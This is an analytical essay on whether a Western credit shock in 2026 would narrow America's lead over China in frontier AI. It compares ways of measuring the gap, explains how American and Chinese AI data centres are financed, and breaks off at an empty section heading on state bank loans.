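# How a Western credit shock would change the US–China balance in frontier AI

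## What a credit shock is, and how far China trails in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies lead the field, with the Americans ahead. Building these models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which American companies increasingly pay for with money raised from bond buyers, banks, investment funds and shareholders. Chinese companies rely more on state banks, government funds and state-owned companies, though they also spend their own cash and sell shares in Hong Kong. Some analysts therefore think a crisis in Western credit markets would slow American AI, largely spare Chinese AI, and so shrink the American lead. The sell-off in AI debt and shares that began in October 2026 is a partial test of that idea.

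### The price of credit and access to it

When a company sells a bond, lenders start from the interest rate on a government bond of the same length, which they treat as safe, and add a margin, called the credit spread, for the chance that the company will not pay them back. Traders measure the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the US government pays 4% a year to borrow for ten years and a cloud company pays 5.2%, the company's spread is 120 basis points.

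A credit shock is a sudden rise in the cost of borrowing, a fall in its availability, or both. The cost can jump even if spreads over government rates don't change, because government rates can rise too. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects trouble from rising government rates. In an October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *谁会刺破AI泡沫* (2026), he argued that bond investors worried about government debt could push up long-term rates until credit was too tight for AI companies to keep expanding. Anyone watching only AI companies' spreads would notice such a shock late.

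Higher interest rates affect borrowers differently from a refusal to lend. An extra 200 basis points on a $10 billion loan costs $200 million a year. A company that expects a data centre to earn 15% a year will still build it, but one that expects 7% may not, so higher rates stop the least profitable projects first. When lenders refuse to lend at any rate, a company can build only what its own cash covers, however profitable the project.

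The rating agency S&P cut its rating of Oracle, a cloud company that is building data centres for OpenAI, to BBB-minus in July 2026, according to *高負債、高槓桿、高周轉*, an opinion article from the Hong Kong outlet HK01. BBB-minus is the lowest investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds have rules against buying debt rated any lower, so one more cut would drive some lenders away and raise the rate that the rest demand. On one project, lenders agreed to the deal only after Oracle guaranteed the debt itself, according to the same article.

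A fall in share prices is not in itself a credit shock, because it makes shareholders poorer without changing what the company owes. HK01 contrasts the 2000 crash, when the Nasdaq index lost 78% but the banking system avoided heavy damage, with the 2008 crash, when many financial institutions failed although the houses were still there. Internet companies in 2000 had mostly spent their shareholders' money, whereas AI builders today are also spending a great deal of borrowed money.

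The two kinds of fall feed each other. A loss-making company that sells shares to pay its bills raises less when the price drops, which leaves less equity to protect its lenders. Credit risk can also push share prices down. In July 2026 news emerged that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, was in talks to underwrite $250 billion of a data centre that OpenAI would run. Nvidia's shares fell sharply, according to Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI*. Shareholders were reacting to a credit risk, though no lender had yet withdrawn credit.

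### Three ways to measure the gap

Analysts measure China's lag behind the United States in months of model performance, in compute (the computing capacity, mostly AI chips, that companies use to train and run models), or in money.

The calendar lag is the number of months since American models first reached the level of today's best Chinese models. The best-known figures of this kind make a slightly different comparison, between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

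The lag between the best open-weight and closed models can overstate or understate how far China trails the United States. People often treat it as the gap between the countries because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. If the best open-weight model is Chinese, China's lag is at most the open-versus-closed lag, and it may be shorter because Chinese companies can keep their best models closed. But American companies publish open-weight models too. If one of theirs is the best, the figure compares American models with each other, and China could be further behind than it suggests.

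Analysts who compare the countries directly estimate somewhat longer lags. Lu Ting, chief China economist at the bank Nomura, put the gap at perhaps six months and at most a year, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*中美AI之爭 分析指中國優勢是國家級基建*). In *中美AI發展的路徑不同*, the Hong Kong columnist Tao Dong puts it at about six months at the start of 2026, three to four at mid-year, and about six again since. He blames the return to six months mainly on American export controls and the shortage of compute they cause. These are informed judgements, and neither man describes a method. Still, Tao's estimates suggest that the lag can roughly halve and then double within a year without a credit shock.

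The gap looks smaller in percentages. Lee reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the leading American and Chinese models in March. Hindustan Times reports that K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, is 95% as clever on widely used benchmarks as Fable 5, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic. These percentages do not convert into months, though. When two models score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference on harder work that the test leaves out.

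All these figures also cover only models that companies have released. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned at an industry conference in Beijing against concluding from public open models that the gap was closing. He said American companies had a good deal of work they had not shown and the gap might even be growing, according to a *South China Morning Post* report carried by Inc. Russia. Four to seven months is a fair working figure for released models. The lag behind what American laboratories hold internally is probably longer, unless Chinese laboratories hold back as much.

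The gap in compute is far wider. At the same conference, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI had between ten and a hundred times the computing capacity available in China. He gave any Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking them within three to five years. *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект*, published later by the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, says American companies have nearly eight times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, a lower figure for which it gives no source. Lin's range is an insider's rough impression and the eightfold figure has no stated method, so neither supports an estimate more precise than roughly ten times, with a wide margin of error.

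Lin said that meeting customers' daily demand already took up most of Chinese computing capacity, while OpenAI and others were putting enormous resources into research on next-generation models. If he is right, China trails by more in compute for research than in total compute.

Spending is the least precise of these measures. Chinese companies and public bodies will spend between an eighth and a quarter as much on AI this year as Americans will, depending on what is counted, according to a Chinese think-tank report covered in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). The totals are also hard to compare because land, labour and some equipment cost less in China, while export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips.

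China has perhaps a tenth of America's compute but is only about half a year behind. Part of the explanation may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this, and where it happens, American spending pays for some Chinese progress. Chinese engineers have also become very good at getting results from inferior chips. The compute gap therefore can't be used to predict how many months of its lead America would lose if its spending fell.

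### Insulated, or already short of money

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, a December 2025 comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that a crash would help China. On this argument, a burst bubble would squeeze American AI companies, which would cut staff, raise prices and turn towards defence contracts, where government money is reliable. China would be in "a unique position to endure – and potentially capitalize" because it draws on a mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital, and its developers have favoured smaller, cheaper open-source models. While Western companies retreated to premium customers, Chinese suppliers would win over developing countries with low prices, as they did with solar panels and mobile phones. As those countries adopted more Chinese technology, switching back would become harder, until Chinese systems were the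 standard in much of the world.

The comment concedes that China is "not watertight from shocks" and presents its scenario as one hypothetical future. But it also relies on a claim that large language models were reaching a performance plateau, which the models that followed in 2026 have not supported. The argument doesn't need that claim, because a rise in long-term interest rates could end the boom even while the technology kept improving.

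The Chatham House thesis concerns market share, and American companies could lose most customers in the developing world and still have the best models. In a commentary for ORF Middle East, Pranoy Jainendran goes further and argues that a collapse could let China replace the United States as the leading technological power, with proprietary advances towards human-level AI passing into Chinese hands. He describes the damage to American companies but does not explain how Chinese laboratories would get the chips to take their place. China may not be the only beneficiary, since a later Chatham House chapter lists worries about an AI valuation bubble among the trends that could open the race to a wider range of competitors.

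Peng Wensheng, chief economist of the Chinese investment bank CICC, sees the same difference in spending but draws a gloomier conclusion for China. In his July commentary in Caixin, *AI投资热* (2026), he writes that America risks excess investment and a burst bubble, while China risks investing too little and falling behind in the technology. The headline puts America's pressure at the "back end" and China's at the "front end".

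An English digest from Caixin Global, which the publisher labels as AI-generated, explains the reasoning. An internet platform costs little to expand and gains from every new user. A large language model needs heavy spending on chips, data and electricity, costs money each time someone uses it, and gives its maker no comparable monopoly. Much of its value therefore goes to the rest of the economy, so private investors who count only their own returns will invest less than would be good for society. In America a stock-market bubble makes up the shortfall, because euphoric investors fund projects that sober ones would refuse. China has no such bubble, and it faces export controls, subdued capital markets, a long property slump, and cheap labour that weakens the incentive to automate. Peng wants Beijing to make up the shortfall with industrial policy and bank credit, and he accepts that some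 projects will be wasted. CICC earns fees when Chinese companies raise capital, so his call for more of it deserves some caution, though this doesn't affect whether the economic argument is sound.

Peng and Chatham House agree that America may overbuild and crash, but they disagree about what China's low spending means. Chatham House sees it as part of a sturdier approach, while Peng sees it as a weakness that exists before any shock. If Peng is right, a crash would take away America's accidental subsidy without giving China one, and China would gain only if its government chose to spend. The marked drop in American shares in the autumn does not seem to have settled the question for him. In *关于AI创新融资的几点观察和思考* (2026), published on 2 November after the drop, he still described the market as worried about both an American bubble and Chinese underinvestment.

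### Four links

For a Western credit shock to narrow the American lead, each of these has to hold:

1. American spending falls. Dearer or scarcer credit has to stop projects that companies would otherwise have built, and companies with enough cash of their own may carry on regardless.
2. Chinese spending does not fall, or falls by much less. Tao notes that Chinese technology giants are also close to spending more cash than they bring in, although he thinks banks, telecom operators and local-government companies are keen to fund data centres. Chinese companies also raise money in New York, where Alibaba and Baidu have listed their shares, as CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out.
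3. Chinese money becomes compute. Hindustan Times describes Chinese companies as short of chips to buy more than of capital, and doubts that Alibaba can carry out even its existing $53 billion plan. Dir.bg makes the opposite diagnosis, that money may now be a bigger obstacle than chips. If chips are the constraint, extra state money achieves little in the short run.
4. Compute becomes better models. Tao's account of 2026, in which the lag lengthened because compute ran short, supports this. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, complicates it: he said at the Beijing conference that Chinese researchers excel at getting the most from few chips but still lack the willingness to take risks that would define the next paradigm.

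If each of the four links in this chain had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 24% of the time. The 70% is only an illustration, and the links are not independent, since some make others less likely to hold. A shock severe enough to force deep cuts on the richest American companies would also be the most likely to reach Chinese companies that sell shares to foreign investors. And if Chinese developers do learn from the outputs of American models, a slowdown in America would leave them less to learn from.

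## How American AI spending is financed, and where higher borrowing costs reach it

American companies finance AI data centres in seven main ways. They spend their own cash, sell ordinary bonds, rent from special-purpose vehicles (separate companies that borrow for one project), borrow from private credit funds (investment funds that make loans), borrow against chips, sell high-yield bonds and sell shares. These are listed roughly from least to most dependent on investors' confidence.

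When credit becomes more expensive, companies pay more on new borrowing immediately, but their existing fixed-rate debt keeps its old rate until it matures. A company that sold a ten-year bond at 5% in 2025 pays 5% until 2035, even if traders sell the bond so heavily that its yield, the return a buyer would earn at the current price, rises to 15%. The 15% matters when the company needs to sell a new bond, including one to repay the old one. Floating-rate loans fall in between because their interest moves every few months with short-term market rates, but the lender's margin on top normally stays fixed by the contract.

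### The sell-off since October 2026

Shares and bonds of AI companies began to fall together in October, when investors began to worry that new data centres would earn money too slowly to justify the debt behind them. Lenders did not treat all borrowers alike. A Reuters analysis of 2 December measured how much spreads had widened over three months on 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033.

| Borrower | Rise in spread (basis points) | Extra interest per year on a new $10 billion |
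|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | $15 million |
| All major cloud companies | 18 | $18 million |
| Chipmakers | 30 | $30 million |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon | 61 | $61 million |
| Data-centre projects as a group | 118 | $118 million |
| Oracle | 178 | $178 million |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 290 | $290 million |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 557 | $557 million |

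The figures for groups, for Oracle and for CoreWeave are medians, and the last column is calculated by multiplication. Data-centre owners fare badly because they pay for land and equipment long before they receive any rent. The tenant also matters a great deal, because lenders to a data centre rely largely on its tenant's ability to pay. Amazon will pay the rent at Black Pearl, while CoreWeave, a loss-making company that rents out AI chips, will pay it at Galaxy.

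The corporate bond market as a whole stayed much calmer. In late October the average spread on investment-grade company bonds worldwide jumped to 129 basis points, the widest since May 2025, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which attributed the rise to heavy AI borrowing, higher oil prices and political turmoil in France. The American average was 87, below its ten-year average of about 109. These figures are about five weeks older than the Reuters analysis, so the two are only roughly comparable. Travis King, who runs American investment-grade bonds at Voya Investment Management, said spreads looked tight at the index level but that things were a mess underneath.

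Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) also describes investors moving out of AI shares and into bonds as yields hit new highs, so even Alphabet was probably paying more than the extra 15 basis points. Still, by early December CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, unlike Alphabet's, were clearly in a credit shock.

### Company cash and ordinary bonds

Wider credit spreads don't affect spending that a company funds with its own cash. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid for most of the early building this way, but their plans now require more cash than they generate. A Reuters report of 3 November put the big technology companies' combined spending this year at more than $730 billion. Each extra data centre reduces free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings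 and chips), and the companies increasingly borrow to cover the shortfall.

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, borrow mostly by selling bonds to insurers, pension funds and other large investors. No particular building or chip secures these bonds, so lenders rely on the profits of the whole company. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of which run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. By early December 2026 they had sold another $279 billion that year, Reuters found.

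Higher borrowing costs barely matter to the four richest companies. An extra 15 basis points on all $279 billion would add about $420 million a year in interest. That is less than a tenth of 1% of what the technology companies are spending, and too little to make them cancel a data centre.

Meta worries that it may not be able to raise enough money. Wallstreetcn reports that Meta's spending commitments rose from about $700 billion in July to about $825 billion in October, and that the company was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Meta told investors it wanted to secure funding before its competitors used up the available sources. Meta is profitable enough to pay higher interest rates, but it and other equally rich borrowers could still exhaust what bond investors are willing to hold in one industry.

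Oracle sells the same kind of bond but has a much harder time, because its debt far exceeds the cash it generates. It can probably afford an extra 178 basis points on new bonds. The bigger danger is a downgrade to below investment grade, which would drive some of its lenders away.

### Special-purpose vehicles and private credit

A hyperscaler can get a data centre without taking on most of the debt by arranging for a separate company to borrow instead. In the usual arrangement, according to BIS, investors put equity into the new company, which borrows the rest privately and then buys or builds the data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or promises to buy the capacity, and may add guarantees. It pays years of rent, which repays the lenders, instead of making one large purchase, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing"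 because the obligation works much like a debt.

Private credit funds and other large investors hold most of the vehicles' debt, secured by the lease and often the data centre, and banks provide extra funding lines. A new vehicle pays the higher spread immediately, while an existing one pays it only if it has to refinance debt that comes due before the rent has paid it off. The BIS names that refinancing pressure as one way a shock could spread. It also points to private lenders who lend freely in good times and pull back in bad ones, and to guarantees that can make a company responsible for a failed vehicle's debt that it had kept off its books.

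Anthropic rents chips in much the same way. A vehicle bought Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, puts the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion. Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google and supplies them, guarantees $29 billion of that. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the loan as two senior layers of about $6 billion and $25 billion and a junior layer of $4.5 billion. Broadcom supports the senior layers against a fall in the chips' value, so senior lenders are relying mainly on Broadcom. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's own bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt yields around 8.5%.

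Private loans rarely trade, so lenders' caution shows up in fewer deals rather than in a daily spread. Anthropic could still get private credit in the last week of October, well into the sell-off, when Blackstone agreed with Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley to provide $63 billion for Broadcom chips and networking gear. One deal for a fast-growing tenant is little evidence about weaker borrowers. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said the following week that demand for computing power was running well ahead of supply, but that the rising cost of capital and investors' scepticism would slow the pace. Blackstone profits when companies build more, so his warning of a slowdown is more credible than his claim about demand.

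Suppliers lend to their customers too. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the chip leases, through notes that the holder can convert into Anthropic shares, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The notes carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of requiring cash payments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Without payment, each $10 billion would grow to about $15.4 billion over five years. This suits a company that is short of cash today, but it postpones the financial strain to the 2030s.

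Broadcom now sells to Anthropic, lends to it and guarantees debt on its leases. Broadcom also expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose those sales just as lenders called on the guarantees. Bond investors seem to have noticed this risk, since Broadcom's median spread of 123 basis points is the highest of the five large chipmakers that Reuters examined.

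### Loans against chips, and what they leave for other lenders

CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud, a newer type of cloud company that rents out AI chips and depends heavily on debt. It borrows mainly through delayed-draw term loans. After CoreWeave signs a customer, lenders commit to a loan for that contract, and CoreWeave draws the money in stages as it buys the chips. The chips and the customer's payments secure the loan. According to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, these loans cover 70% to 100% of the spending on each contract. CoreWeave pays between 2.25 and 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, an American overnight lending rate. Loans for contracts with investment-grade customers are at the low end of that range, and loans for contracts with AI laboratories are near the top.

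A loan that CoreWeave has already signed keeps its margin, so the autumn's wider spreads don't affect it. But a rise in SOFR increases CoreWeave's interest costs on the loan unless the company has hedged against it.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) read seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements for *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that the cash from each contract goes first into its own account and repays its own loan. Only what remains reaches the parent company, which has to pay the interest on its unsecured bonds, its debts to suppliers and the part of each project that the loans don't cover. This explains why CoreWeave expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next chip-backed loan, while its unsecured bonds yield about 17.5%.

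CoreWeave's debt cost an average of 7.9%, not 17.5%, at the end of September, down 2.5 points from a year before. But it owes almost $47 billion, according to Gulf News, and its quarterly interest bill of $846 million is already four times its operating income. Refinancing all of its debt at 17.5% would raise annual interest from roughly $3.7 billion to $8.2 billion.

CoreWeave's managers say they will not issue unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. They plan to rely instead on contract loans, supplier credit, cash from the business, and customer prepayments. CoreWeave (2026) expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. In effect, customers are providing money that bondholders would otherwise have lent, which works as long as those customers have cash to spare. Nvidia, whose backing has helped neoclouds borrow, has become more selective. According to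 the analyst Nick Patience, it said in November that its commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and working capacity.

### Selling shares

A company that sells shares doesn't have to repay the money or pledge assets against it, so this is the safest kind of funding for the company. It is also the hardest to count on in advance, because the share price depends on market sentiment on the day of the sale. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which all supply AI computing, lost more than 30% of their share value in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026).

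Anthropic had the opposite experience. In its updated prospectus of 17 November, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, it and its founders sold 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, even though the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 4.4% in a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The $81.3 billion includes a $26 billion private placement, of which Nvidia took $10 billion, so some of the demand came from a company that sells chips to Anthropic's suppliers.

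Anthropic keeps about $79.4 billion of the proceeds of its IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Added to the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June, that makes about $211 billion, not counting anything it has spent or raised since. In the autumn, investors were willing to fund a company that makes leading models while they pulled out of companies that build data centres. But Anthropic needs those data centres, and most of its new cash will eventually go to the companies that build them as rent.

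### What a higher rate does to a chip purchase

A company that borrows P at a yearly interest rate r and repays it in n equal yearly instalments pays, each year:

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The formula calculates the equal instalment that repays P in n payments at interest rate r. For $10 billion of chips financed over five years, it gives these results.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Total interest over five years | Chips the 7% payment would buy |
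|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $2.44 billion | $2.19 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 12% | $2.77 billion | $3.87 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 17.5% | $3.16 billion | $5.81 billion | $7.7 billion |

Between the first and last rows, the interest rate rises from 7% to 17.5%, but the yearly payment rises by only 30%. Chips lose value quickly, so the company has to repay the loan quickly, and most of each payment is principal. Even an interest-free loan would cost $2 billion a year. Higher rates have a larger effect on payments for buildings and power equipment, which last longer and can be financed over more years. Borrowing the same $10 billion over 20 years costs $0.94 billion a year at 7% and nearly twice as much, $1.82 billion, at 17.5%.

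Strong demand can absorb a 30% rise in the cost of chips. CoreWeave says that rental prices for its older chips rose by 30% to 50% in a single quarter, which helps new contracts but not existing ones. If falling demand caused the credit shock, rents would drop while interest costs rose, and the same 30% rise in chip costs could wipe out the profit on a new contract.

A refusal to lend reduces chip purchases more than a higher interest rate does. Suppose a neocloud has $1 billion of its own to spend on chips. If lenders cover 90% of the price, it can buy $10 billion worth. If they cover only 70%, the bottom of CoreWeave's range, it can buy $3.3 billion worth at the same interest rate. If nobody lends, it can buy only $1 billion worth. Cutting the loan from 90% to 70% of the price reduces the purchase by two-thirds, while raising the rate from 7% to 17.5% reduces what the same yearly payment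 can buy by less than a quarter. Customer deposits and supplier credit can make up some of the difference, which is why CoreWeave's prepayments matter more to its plans than the yield on its bonds.

### Which laboratories depend on the weaker borrowers

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can draw on their parent companies' enormous profits, so they are the least exposed to a credit shock. SpaceX, whose AI arm builds the Grok models, depends more on lenders. According to Wallstreetcn, in October it was trying to borrow $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, with an interest rate of around 8.3% on the lower-rated bonds.

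OpenAI looks the most vulnerable of the leading developers. Oracle is building data centres for it, and it is a customer of CoreWeave. Of the large AI companies Reuters named, those two saw the spreads on their bonds widen the most. OpenAI has also put off its stock-market listing until 2027, so it can't yet raise money as Anthropic did. But its contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much capacity it would lose if Oracle or CoreWeave had to cut back.

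Anthropic, whose contracts are public at least in outline, owns very little hardware. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the total for all the named deals at roughly $800 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which can borrow cheaply, account for at least $269 billion of that. Leases of Broadcom equipment come to about $161 billion, and SpaceX's AI arm may supply up to $120.5 billion.

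The neoclouds Nscale and Lambda account for about $86 billion, roughly a tenth of the total, and both are already in difficulty. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline to secure a building, and that the Nscale deal, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on financing that nobody has found yet. Anthropic has plenty of money to pay Nscale, but Nscale still needs a lender to fund it until the rent begins.

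Anthropic itself can also run into trouble if its revenue falls short of its compute commitments. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of the compute spending Anthropic then planned was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use (cited in IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). Most of its revenue, by contrast, depends on usage, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, against third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year.

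Anthropic can sustain that gap while revenue grows and cash is plentiful. If revenue stalled, some of its other funding could shrink when Anthropic needed it most. Rijo notes that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic has also warned that certain defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and restrict its use of the $42 billion from Broadcom.

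A laboratory short of compute would probably cut research first. Serving customers brings in revenue now, while research brings it in later, if at all, so a company with fixed bills has a strong reason to protect the compute that serves customers. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. A company that cut research for long would fall behind its rivals and lose customers to them.

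### Why the damage would appear from 2028

Projects that are already financed will mostly go ahead, because lenders have signed the loans, tenants owe the rent, and a half-built data centre earns nothing. Suppose a $10 billion project is expected to earn $700 million a year, a 7% return, and its owner has already spent $6 billion. Spending the remaining $4 billion would bring in the full $700 million, a return of 17.5% on that money. Leaving aside wear and tear, the owner could finance that $4 billion at the yield on CoreWeave's bonds and still break even, but a new project with a 7% return would not be worth starting at that rate.

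Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If lenders turned down a project in the spring of 2027, the resulting shortage of computing power would begin between the spring and autumn of 2028. New sites can take longer because they need land and power before chips can go in. S&P recently downgraded the bonds of Edged Compute after delays to a power line pushed the opening of its Chicago data centre into 2028.

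Much of the capacity due in 2028 and later does not yet have committed funding. CoreWeave's funding plan runs only to the end of 2027, and more than three-quarters of its committed spending over that period is tied to investment-grade and other business customers, leaving a smaller share for AI laboratories. Anthropic expects another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, but it will pay only as suppliers make the chips available and meet deployment conditions. The suppliers still have to raise much of the money for that capacity.

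Richer companies could take over some abandoned projects. If a neocloud can't afford a chip, Microsoft or Alphabet may buy it, and the United States keeps the compute. If the four richest companies kept investing, a shock confined to neoclouds and Oracle would mostly shift computing power between American companies, with some delay. Total capacity would fall much further if those four also cut back, or if lenders stopped funding the special-purpose vehicles that build for them. The federal government might also intervene.

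The length of the shock matters as much as its depth. If lenders returned by mid-2027, companies could make up most of the lost orders, and model developers might notice only a few late deliveries. Two years without new lending would leave a capacity gap from 2028 into 2030.

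## How Chinese AI spending is financed

Chinese companies pay for AI data centres mostly with profits from older businesses, bank loans and share sales. The state's investment funds put most of their AI money into chipmaking, but the state also owns the large banks and telecoms companies that finance part of the other AI spending. The fullest public account is *Examining China's AI Financing* by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, which the American research firm Rhodium Group published in September 2026. It covers 13 companies: the internet platforms Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecoms operators; the model developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax; and four data-centre operators.

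### About a sixth of American spending

Tian and Wright forecast that Chinese capital expenditure on AI will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, and grow another 39% in 2027, to about $193 billion. The 2026 figure is about 17% of the roughly $800 billion that American companies will invest in data centres this year. The forecast for China is based on companies' own spending plans. ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, contributes the most to this year's growth.

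China's data-centre investment was about a tenth of America's in 2025, according to a Rhodium estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. China has gained ground since then, though less than the doubling of its spending suggests. In November 2025 Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecast about half of what Rhodium now expects China to invest in 2026. According to Lee, that $70 billion was already 15% to 20% of what American hyperscalers were then expected to spend. The Chinese forecast has since doubled, but the ratio has barely moved because American plans rose almost as fast. Some of the doubling comes from Rhodium's wider definition, as Goldman counted only internet companies.

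China looks much closer to the United States in data-centre electrical capacity than in spending. Caixin (2026), citing research by the rating agency Moody's, reports that China had 28 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025 and the United States had 52. China's lower land and construction costs explain some of the difference between the spending and capacity ratios. The capacity figures also include ordinary data centres that run websites and company software, so they are a poor guide to how many AI chips each country has.

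### Cash from shopping, games and advertising

A Chinese platform company can run its AI business at a loss because its other businesses make money. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, is thought to earn over 1 billion yuan a day from advertising. Those figures come from the Rhodium report by way of Huxiu (虎嗅网). ByteDance earns far more from selling its models to businesses than from the chatbot, but advertising still covers most of the costs.

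In December 2025, the way Chinese companies financed AI looked cautious. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, said that parent companies funded the leading Chinese developers from internal cash flow, without needing outside lenders. She calculated that big Chinese cloud companies were spending 50% of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure, compared with 71% for their American counterparts (Liu 2025, *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*).

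Xiong was right about where the money came from, but the margin of safety has since disappeared. Rhodium found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Their free cash flow was much worse in the third quarter.

| Company and period | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Free cash flow (billion yuan) |
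|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, year to March 2025 | 86 | +73.9 |
| Alibaba, year to March 2026 | 126 | −46.6 |
| Alibaba, July to September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 |
| Tencent, July to September 2026 | 81.4 | −69.1 |

These figures are all for money spent. The yearly ones come from BOFIT and Alibaba (2026), and the quarterly ones from The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* and The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). In the year to March, Alibaba's capital expenditure was about 165% of its operating cash flow, more than three times the share Xiong had calculated for the industry a few months earlier. Data-centre spending and large losses in a price war over fast deliveries both raised Alibaba's ratio.

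Tencent's free cash flow was negative even though it made a net profit of 63.6 billion yuan in the quarter. Without advance payments for computing power, free cash flow would have been plus 16.9 billion, so the company must have prepaid about 86 billion yuan, more than its entire capital expenditure. Prepayments lower free cash flow in the quarter they are made but reduce what the company has to pay for computing in later quarters. However, Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter, so investors can't treat them as a one-off.

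Neither Tencent nor Alibaba is close to running out of money. Tencent ended September with net debt of 13.7 billion yuan, about three weeks' profit, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Tencent expects its capital expenditure to stay near its peak through 2027 and fall from 2028. Alibaba has about $33 billion more in cash and liquid investments than it owes, and expects its free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, according to the German article *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026). If Alibaba kept losing cash at the third-quarter rate, the $33 billion would run out around the spring of 2028, a few months too early, but it could easily borrow to cover the difference.

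The weak point in this financing is its dependence on Chinese consumer spending. Domestic consumption accounted for 57% of the big cloud companies' revenue in 2025, through e-commerce, entertainment and advertising. Profits at Alibaba's e-commerce group fell 44% in its last financial year, mainly because of the price war. Cloud computing isn't yet profitable enough to make up for this. Alibaba's cloud business had a profit margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 39% for Amazon's and 34% for Google's on a roughly comparable measure.

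### Loans from state banks

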